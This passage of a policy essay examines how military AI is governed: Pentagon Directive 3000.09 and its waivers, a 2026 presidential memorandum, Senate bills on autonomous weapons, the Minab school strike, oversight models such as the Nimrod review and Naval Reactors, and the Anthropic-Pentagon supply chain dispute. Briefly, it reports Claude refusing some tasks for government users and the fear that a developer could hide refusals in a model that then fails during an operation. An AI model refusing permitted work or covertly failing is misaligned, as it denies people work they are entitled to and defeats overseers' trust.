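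The waiver is narrower than that criticism suggests. It covers the senior approvals and the reviewers' checklist, but not the duties to test a weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the Department of Defense's directive. A service with a waiver must still test the weapon, but the three officials who could have found the tests inadequate no longer have to look at them. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would still oversee the largest programmes. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

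A directive is also weaker than a statute because the people it restrains can change it. A deputy secretary signed Directive 3000.09, and a successor who found even its waiver process too restrictive could sign a looser version. The Department of Homeland Security has loosened its own AI directive. The department's chief AI officer cannot waive a statute, but MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revision lets the officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on certain uses of AI.

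Guidance below the level of a directive is weaker still. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI in a memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Most teams had taken at least some first steps, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

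### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to test AI systems rigorously and use only reliable and controllable ones. It requires the updated directive to respect the chain of command but does not mention human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon could therefore tighten its testing rules or drop the senior review, and defend either change as carrying out the president's order.

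The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it, as Homeland Security did with its revision.

The memorandum limits exceptions for suppliers more strictly than Directive 3000.09 limits waivers for weapons. Agencies must cut ties with companies that repeatedly act against the president's AI policy. An agency head may keep such a company for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the decision in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The Pentagon could add the same time limit and reporting requirement to the directive without slowing urgent deployments.

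### Attempts to put limits into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved limits on military AI as part of its annual defence bill. The Republican majority accepted text that mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and included much of another by Senator Mark Kelly. Three other Democratic senators had introduced their own bills, which MeriTalk compared.

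| Proposal | Nuclear weapons | Lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | Weapons must allow appropriate human judgement, and operators must be able to supervise and stop them |
| AI Guardrails Act (Elissa Slotkin) | AI may not authorise a launch | Autonomous systems may not carry out lethal strikes without human authorisation |
| HALO Act (Adam Schiff) | Humans must take part in any decision to use one | A designated commander keeps ultimate authority |
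| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Kirsten Gillibrand) | Restricts AI in their use and bans it from choosing their targets | Restricts fully autonomous weapons; senior officials must approve "high-consequence actions" |

The proposals agree on nuclear launches, for which no American commander is seeking more autonomy. They differ on conventional weapons. Suppose an officer sends 50 drones over a battlefield to destroy any artillery they find. Under the Senate text, the officer's decision to launch them might count as appropriate human judgement. Slotkin's bill would forbid the attack if each strike needs its own authorisation, but not if one approval can cover the mission. Schiff's would permit it if a named commander was in charge.

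The Senate text would make the existing senior review law. If Congress also copied the current waiver wording, the deputy secretary could still set the review aside in secret, now with statutory authority. Congress could instead require a written finding, an expiry date and a report to its armed services committees for any waiver.

The Senate text and the HALO Act would also require the Pentagon to keep records of the data and reasoning behind the choice of targets. The Senate text would add a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, while the HALO Act would add confidential channels for staff to report misuse or dangers. Near misses are especially useful to record because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but operators must be able to report them without fear of punishment.

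Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate text would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The title refers to a dispute in which Anthropic sought similar limits in its Pentagon contract.

None of this was law by early December. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). That bill orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's bill a week earlier over the same war. Kelly himself had voted against it in committee despite its AI provisions.

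Staff from both chambers have been negotiating a compromise since September. If Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) does not list the AI limits among the major disputes. This may mean that the limits are likely to survive, or only that spending matters more to the negotiators. If the bills expire, Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee that writes the next one.

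The same Senate bill would authorise a new military command for robotic weapons. Without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to an internal Pentagon memo of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress passes nothing, the Pentagon may therefore still get part of its new command, but without the limits on what the command may use.

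### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that 175 people died, most of them young girls. The school was near a military base and had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but had been separate from the compound since at least 2016. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

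American officials have told journalists that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI led to the strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Speaking about AI in the war generally, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has said that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force.

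These accounts may all be true. Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and still presented a former military building as one in current military use. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, blames people who failed to update a database and others who built a system fast enough to make that failure deadly. The officials who spoke to the press may have had reasons to blame the software or their colleagues, so their account needs more support than the Pentagon has provided so far.

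If the accounts are right, Directive 3000.09 would probably not have prevented the strike even if everyone had followed it. The missile did not need senior review because it attacked a target that people had chosen, and Maven did not need it because it is unarmed. The directive's checklist requires monitoring for changes in a system's data that could cause failures, which is close to what seems to have gone wrong in Minab, but this requirement applies only to autonomous weapons that go through the review.

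The bills that require a human decision would not have helped much either, because a human apparently made the decision. The Senate committee's record-keeping rules would have helped investigators afterwards, if they cover software like Maven. Reports of earlier near misses might also have shown that the target database was out of date.

A rule limiting the age of the evidence would have been more useful. It could bar commanders from approving a planned target unless an analyst had checked it against images from, say, the previous 30 days. Such images would very probably have revealed a school that had been there for about ten years. If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. For a planned attack, they could do most of the checks before the war began. The rule would need an exception for targets that appear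 suddenly, such as a missile launcher preparing to fire.

American forces already had internal rules for keeping lists of protected places, including schools, and specialist staff to reduce civilian deaths. In 2025, however, the Pentagon moved to close the offices that employed those staff. If the reports of ignored warnings are accurate, the forces would have needed both a better rule about evidence and someone outside the planning unit with the authority to hold back a strike.

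### The loss of a Nimrod

Britain created an internal regulator with that sort of authority after a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in mid-air. The plane exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board.

The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently missed a chance to find it while preparing the aircraft's safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe. BAE left open more than 40% of the hazards it had listed and left another 30% unclassified. The defence ministry's project team and QinetiQ, the ministry's paid independent adviser, accepted the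 work anyway. All three assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's priorities. In the years before the accident, it was trying to cut the cost of military logistics by a fifth, and repeated reorganisations had weakened the posts responsible for airworthiness. A former senior officer told him that engineers in the 1990s had needed to master airworthiness to succeed, but by 2004 they needed to master their budgets. The ministry rewarded people for meeting financial targets, while unsafe wiring and pipes had no immediate effect on anyone's career, so money took priority over the lives of the crew without anyone deciding that it should.

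In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority. It writes the airworthiness rules, certifies military aircraft and can withdraw its approval from companies that design or maintain them. Its head was a senior officer who answered to a top civil servant in the ministry, not to the air force. Named commanders became personally accountable for the risk to life in the aircraft under their command, and must halt flights if they cannot justify that risk.

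The authority still belongs to the ministry, so a defence secretary could weaken it, much as an American one could rewrite Directive 3000.09. Its main protection is the memory of the Nimrod crash and a published report that would embarrass any minister who repeated the mistakes it describes. That protection may fade, but the authority's separate chain of command at least lets its staff object without risking a bad review from an officer who needs the aircraft.

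### Naval reactors and nuclear weapons plants

The US Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, has a much stronger legal position. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. That year President Reagan set the director's term at eight years, long enough to outlast most defense secretaries, and Congress later wrote the arrangement into law. The director is normally a four-star admiral and reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so neither has complete control.

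The programme's authority also comes from its knowledge. It is responsible for the Navy's reactors from design to disposal, and it trains their operators. A ship's captain who wants to ignore a reactor rule must argue with the people who understand the reactor best. The Navy says none of its ships has ever had a reactor accident.

Naval Reactors both builds reactors and regulates them, a combination that Congress ended in civilian nuclear power in 1974. This arrangement probably works for the navy because a single serious accident could close foreign ports to nuclear ships and end the programme, which gives the engineers a strong interest in safety. Military AI has no such office. Companies build the models and many units use them, so a Pentagon regulator would depend on its suppliers for knowledge, as the British ministry depended on BAE.

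In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of five experts outside the Energy Department, to oversee safety at the department's nuclear weapons plants. The board can inspect plants and demand information, but it can only recommend changes and cannot fine anyone or close a building. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons for a rejection. Secretaries have usually accepted at least part of what the board recommended, because a refusal gives Congress and the press something specific to question.

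In 2018 the department issued an internal order restricting the board's access to information and buildings. In response, Congress passed a law that strengthened the board's rights, and the department revised its order. If the board's access had depended only on another internal order, the department's 2018 order would have been final.

No statute has fixed the board's weaknesses. Vacancies left it without a quorum in 2025, so it could not issue formal recommendations. It also depends on officials caring about criticism. Still, Congress could fairly easily create a similar body for classified AI by giving a small panel security clearances, access to test results and the right to a written answer from the defense secretary. Because the panel could not give orders, it would be less exposed to the Supreme Court's ruling on presidential dismissals.

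### Risks that a commander may accept

Military officers can object that war requires accepting risks, and that a safety regulator far from the fighting should not decide which ones. A commander may have to send a crew through enemy fire to rescue others, or use a new drone before engineers have finished testing it because the old ones no longer work. Caution can also get people killed, since a defensive weapon that waits for permission to fire may let a missile through.

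This is a good argument about operational risk, which depends on the enemy, the mission and the consequences of not acting. Commanders know these things better than regulators do, but they usually cannot judge whether the equipment itself is safe. The Nimrod's crew accepted the danger of flying over Afghanistan, but they did not know that a fuel leak could reach a hot pipe, so they could not have accepted that risk.

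Commanders need accurate information about their equipment to make good decisions. Suppose an officer plans 100 attacks using target-recognition software, believing it is wrong in 1% of attacks, and so expects one mistake. If the true rate is 5%, there will be about five mistakes, and the officer might have chosen another weapon had they known the true rate. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, similarly said that humans must be confident that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it" (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Directive 3000.09 calls for a low enough risk of unintended attacks "while meeting mission objectives", and instructs commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing.

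Safety rules that protect equipment can increase the risk to an operation. In 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board, probably after a leak led its reactor to shut down. The safety procedures of the time required the crew to cut off the steam that could have driven the submarine towards the surface. Naval Reactors then changed the procedures so that crews could use some of the remaining steam and restart the reactor faster. The engineers who had written the rule could work out how far to relax it safely, which a captain could not have done in a sinking submarine.

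Some military equipment has a "battle short", a switch that lets the crew bypass certain safety cut-outs in combat. Designers decide beforehand which protections the switch can remove, and the commander decides when to use it. The armed forces could treat AI the same way, by testing a version with fewer safeguards before a war and specifying who may switch to it. Most of the argument for an open-ended waiver would then no longer apply, because the person making the urgent decision would be choosing whether to use a system whose dangers testers had already measured.

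A commander also has less right to accept a risk when it falls on people who have not agreed to it. Soldiers have agreed to some danger, but the children in Minab had not, and neither have the people whom criminals could attack with a model stolen from a military network. A commander may reasonably decide to use an untested drone on an empty battlefield, but should need someone else's approval to use it near a town.

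## When a supplier limits what a government may do

Companies that supply armed forces can also impose limits on them. Anthropic sold the Pentagon its AI model Claude on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop both conditions. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government declared the company a risk to national security.

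### Contract terms and public rules

A contract term that limits how a government uses AI binds only the supplier and the buyer, and normally only they can enforce it. If an army breaks a term that forbids surveillance, the supplier can sue or end the contract, but a person the army spied on has no claim under it. A legislature can ban the same use for every supplier and user, and courts or officials can enforce the ban.

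The Pentagon can also escape a contract term more easily than a statute. It can let the contract expire and buy from a competitor, but Congress would have to vote to repeal a statute.

A supplier can go further and train its model to refuse certain tasks. Enforcing the limit then requires no lawsuit, but the model may also refuse legitimate tasks that resemble forbidden ones.

Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce its two limits on the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no technical means of enforcing them in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic would therefore probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told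 it.

### From a $200 million contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already contained the two prohibitions, but it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance while the prohibitions were in force, so it evidently did not think them dangerous at the time.

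That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The term lets the military use a product for anything the law does not forbid.

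On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns understandable but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Forcing the company to supply Claude because it is too important to lose is hard to reconcile with calling it too dangerous to use.

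Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from specified government work. Officials had normally reserved it for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

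Anthropic estimated that these measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times the contract's maximum value. A supplier may be able to afford losing a contract over a safety limit but not losing this much revenue.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts because the 2018 law provides for review by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

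| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
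| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, by 2–1 |

Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

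Lin also held that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. Officials had skipped required steps. The Pentagon's intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead. There was no evidence that anyone had seriously considered milder measures, and the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Lin blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

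Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that they read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. On that reading, training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it, regardless of Anthropic's reasons.

Katsas also accepted that the restrictions and the dispute could make Claude unreliable for military work. Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority let Hegseth end all use of Claude instead of reviewing its uses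 system by system. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" and covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor whose lawful terms it dislikes. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

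The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently, and Katsas acknowledged that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. The rulings conflict on why the government acted. The Pentagon probably wanted to stop using Claude because of the refusal, but the public quarrel better explains why it went so much further. A disagreement about military uses gave Hegseth no obvious reason to bar a defence contractor from buying Claude for unrelated civilian work.

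There was little evidence that Claude would fail in an operation. One well-documented set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use while speaking to a contractor, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

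The remaining worry was that Anthropic might train a future model to fail. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal ordinary refusals, but perhaps not ones the developer had hidden. Any developer could hide them, though, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is a reason for caution about every supplier's models.

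### What is in force in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law still applies. The Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude to perform the contracts the designation covers. It is unclear whether this ban extends to uses such as a contractor's accounting software that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic's products altogether.

Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic's other business. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government would probably appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in Lin's case by 12 October.

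On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

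Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. This record is weaker evidence than it seems, since it leaves out the cases the full court declined to hear. Still, Henderson's dissent and the majority's broad reading make a rehearing more likely than usual. Even if the court granted one, the designation would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

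The government's conduct has been inconsistent. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in the court record.

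### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and later published parts of the text. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

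The term on surveillance resembles Anthropic's, though the meaning of "intentional" could be disputed. The term on weapons is much weaker. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the term may forbid little that the Pentagon would otherwise do. OpenAI says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if officials later loosen them. It also says that it could end the contract over a violation.

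OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters, runs the models on cloud servers and involves its own security-cleared staff. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". That seems too harsh, because OpenAI may be able to notice misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. But OpenAI's technical control is also a legal weakness. If training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, adjusting its filters while the military is using it presumably does too. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

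Google reached a classified agreement in April 2026 that lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose, according to press reports. Under its reported terms, neither side intends the models to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses. The terms give the public no way to enforce them, and the full contracts remain secret.

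### The government's argument

The government's argument starts from accountability. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that these two officials must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic also accepted that the military makes military decisions. But that authority does not entitle the government to buy any company's product on its own terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal was not a veto. It would be closer to one if only Claude could do the job, or if every capable supplier imposed the same limits.

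Officials also say that the law already prevents the abuses Anthropic fears. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little. The government can reply that even a limit on things it does not plan to do can lead to disputes about borderline cases. For instance, people could disagree about whether an army that searches social media for threats against its bases is conducting mass surveillance.

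Such disputes are most dangerous during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to demand clear terms or buy from another supplier, but it does not justify treating a company that offered to help with the transition as a saboteur.

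### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare is mainly technical. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they act without supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how Claude behaves and where it fails. A developer does know its model better than a commander does, but the commander knows what the alternatives are. A model that makes mistakes may still make fewer than exhausted soldiers.

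Reliability can also improve, so a contract that limits a use because the model is unreliable should specify what evidence would lift the limit. It could forbid the use until the model passed a specified test, run by a party that neither side controls. The Pentagon might have found that easier to accept than an open-ended prohibition. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict the values on which its founders had built the company. Officials have less reason to defer to a supplier on that ground than on a technical one.

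Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can often buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. Suppose an agency buys records on a million people, and an analyst needs an hour to study each person. The work would take 500 analysts a year, so few agencies would attempt it. A model could do it in days. "All lawful uses" can therefore include much more surveillance than before without any legislator deciding that it should.

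This is a convincing argument for changing the law, but a company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation. Anthropic's limit applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could do the same work with a model from a supplier that allows it.

### If Congress had set the same two limits

If Congress had banned both uses before the dispute began, "any lawful use" would have excluded them, and Anthropic could have signed. Michael objected in his memo to terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", but terms banning these two uses would only have repeated the law. The Pentagon would also have struggled to persuade a court that a model endangered national security by refusing to do something illegal. It could still have complained if Claude mistakenly refused lawful tasks.

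The same limits would have applied to OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the Pentagon could not have avoided them by changing suppliers. The careful supplier would not have lost business to the others.

Congress would still have had to define mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, and officials would have been the first to interpret those definitions, often in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a law that covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court agreed that the law allowed this. The public learned of the interpretation from a leak in 2013, and a federal appeals court rejected it in 2015.

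A statute would have needed someone who could detect violations, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Congress could have required the armed forces to keep logs and let an inspector with security clearance read them. The military AI limits in the Senate's 2026 defence bill include some record-keeping, but they are looser on weapons than Anthropic's ban.

Even a clear statute might not have stayed fully in force through the spring of 2026. The war with Iran began the day after the ban on Anthropic, and Congress might well have granted a wartime exception if the president had asked for one. But members would at least have had to vote on the exception, and they could have set an expiry date.

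## Courts, disclosure and whistleblowers

Officials may fail to enforce a limit that Congress has written into law because they are unwilling, short of staff or under orders to do nothing. Enforcement then depends on citizens and states that can sue, and on employees who can tell them what has gone wrong.

### Who can go to court

American courts rarely force a regulator to act. In the early 1980s, death row prisoners asked the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA declined, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Courts can still order an agency to take an action that a statute specifically requires, such as issuing a rule by a set date. But a court would probably not make the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model under the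 FRONTIER Act, because the bill leaves that decision to the Secretary.

Anyone who sues the developer instead must have standing, the right to bring a case. In federal court, plaintiffs must show that they have been injured or soon will be, that the defendant's conduct is the cause, and that a court order would help. People who live beside a polluting factory can usually show this, but someone who fears that a model could help start an epidemic shares the danger with everybody else and cannot easily show that it is imminent.

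Secrecy makes it harder to prove standing to sue. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs, mostly lawyers and human rights groups, could not show that the government had intercepted their calls. But that June, a leaked court order on the National Security Agency's collection of phone records named the American Civil Liberties Union's phone company. This allowed the group to sue, and it won a ruling against bulk collection in 2015.

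Legislators can let more people sue to enforce a law. The Clean Air Act allows "any person" to sue a polluter for breaking an emission limit, usually after giving 60 days' notice. Plaintiffs in federal court must still show an injury. California's SB 53 gives the public no similar right to enforce its safety duties.

### Navy sonar and whales

Even plaintiffs with standing may be unable to stop a military activity, as the Natural Resources Defense Council found when it sued the US Navy over sonar training. In February 2007 the Navy began a series of 14 exercises off southern California, using sonar that can injure or disturb whales and dolphins. Federal law requires an agency to prepare a full environmental impact statement before doing anything that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy wrote a shorter assessment, concluded that the effects would not be significant, and started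 training the same day.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008, Justia), a Supreme Court case about Navy training exercises, the plaintiffs had standing partly because they watched and studied marine mammals. An appeals court calculated from the Navy's own figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to the animals and disturb them 170,000 times. The Navy replied that it had trained in the area for 40 years without a documented injury, and that its estimate for beaked whales was deliberately cautious.

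In January 2008 a trial judge let the exercises continue on six conditions. The Navy objected to two of them, which required it to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to cut the sonar's power by 75% in water conditions that help submarines hide. The Navy then asked a White House council for relief. Five days later the council excused it from the normal procedure because of "emergency circumstances", mainly the judge's order. The lower courts still kept the conditions in place.

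The Supreme Court removed both that November. To obtain an order before trial, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, concluded that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm to the animals, and would still outweigh it if the plaintiffs won at trial. He did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law, and a court could still declare its conduct unlawful or order it to write the statement.

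The lawsuit still led to some restrictions, because the Navy had not challenged the other four conditions, including a ban on sonar within 12 miles of the coast. But the Navy never had to wait for the environmental study, which it expected to finish in January 2009, a month after the last exercise. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that this defeated the purpose of the law, and that the Navy should have asked Congress for an exemption.

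American judges defer to the armed forces on such questions because judges lack military expertise and do not receive daily briefings on threats. They also see defence as mainly the responsibility of the president and Congress. Roberts added that military interests do not always prevail. Lightbody (2019) complains that lower courts had struggled to weigh security against the environment, while the Supreme Court "made the task look easy".

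Courts can more easily justify deferring to the Navy on how badly it needs sonar practice than on whether a wider shutdown zone would ruin that practice. The officers who predicted this harm worked for the Navy, which was the defendant, and nobody had tried the wider zone. They did give a specific reason, which was that one interruption could waste several days of preparation.

A lawsuit over military AI would concern harm to people, which should count for much more than the harm to whales at issue in Winter v. NRDC. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that irreparable harm was likely. Suppose the armed forces skip a required test, creating a 1% chance that a stolen model will help someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, yet there is a 99% chance that the harm won't happen. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in Winter favoured a sliding scale, on which plaintiffs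 with a strong legal case can win an order with weaker proof of harm. A judge could extend that approach to harms that are improbable but enormous.

Congress can also decide in advance what remedy courts must order. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, because the Endangered Species Act did not let judges weigh costs against benefits. Congress exempted the dam the next year. An AI statute could similarly forbid the use of untested models and require courts to enforce the ban. A government that badly needed such a model would then have to ask legislators for an exemption.

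### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue an AI developer without a federal regulator or a law about AI. They can use consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead customers, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. They can also demand documents before suing. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about its treatment of users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

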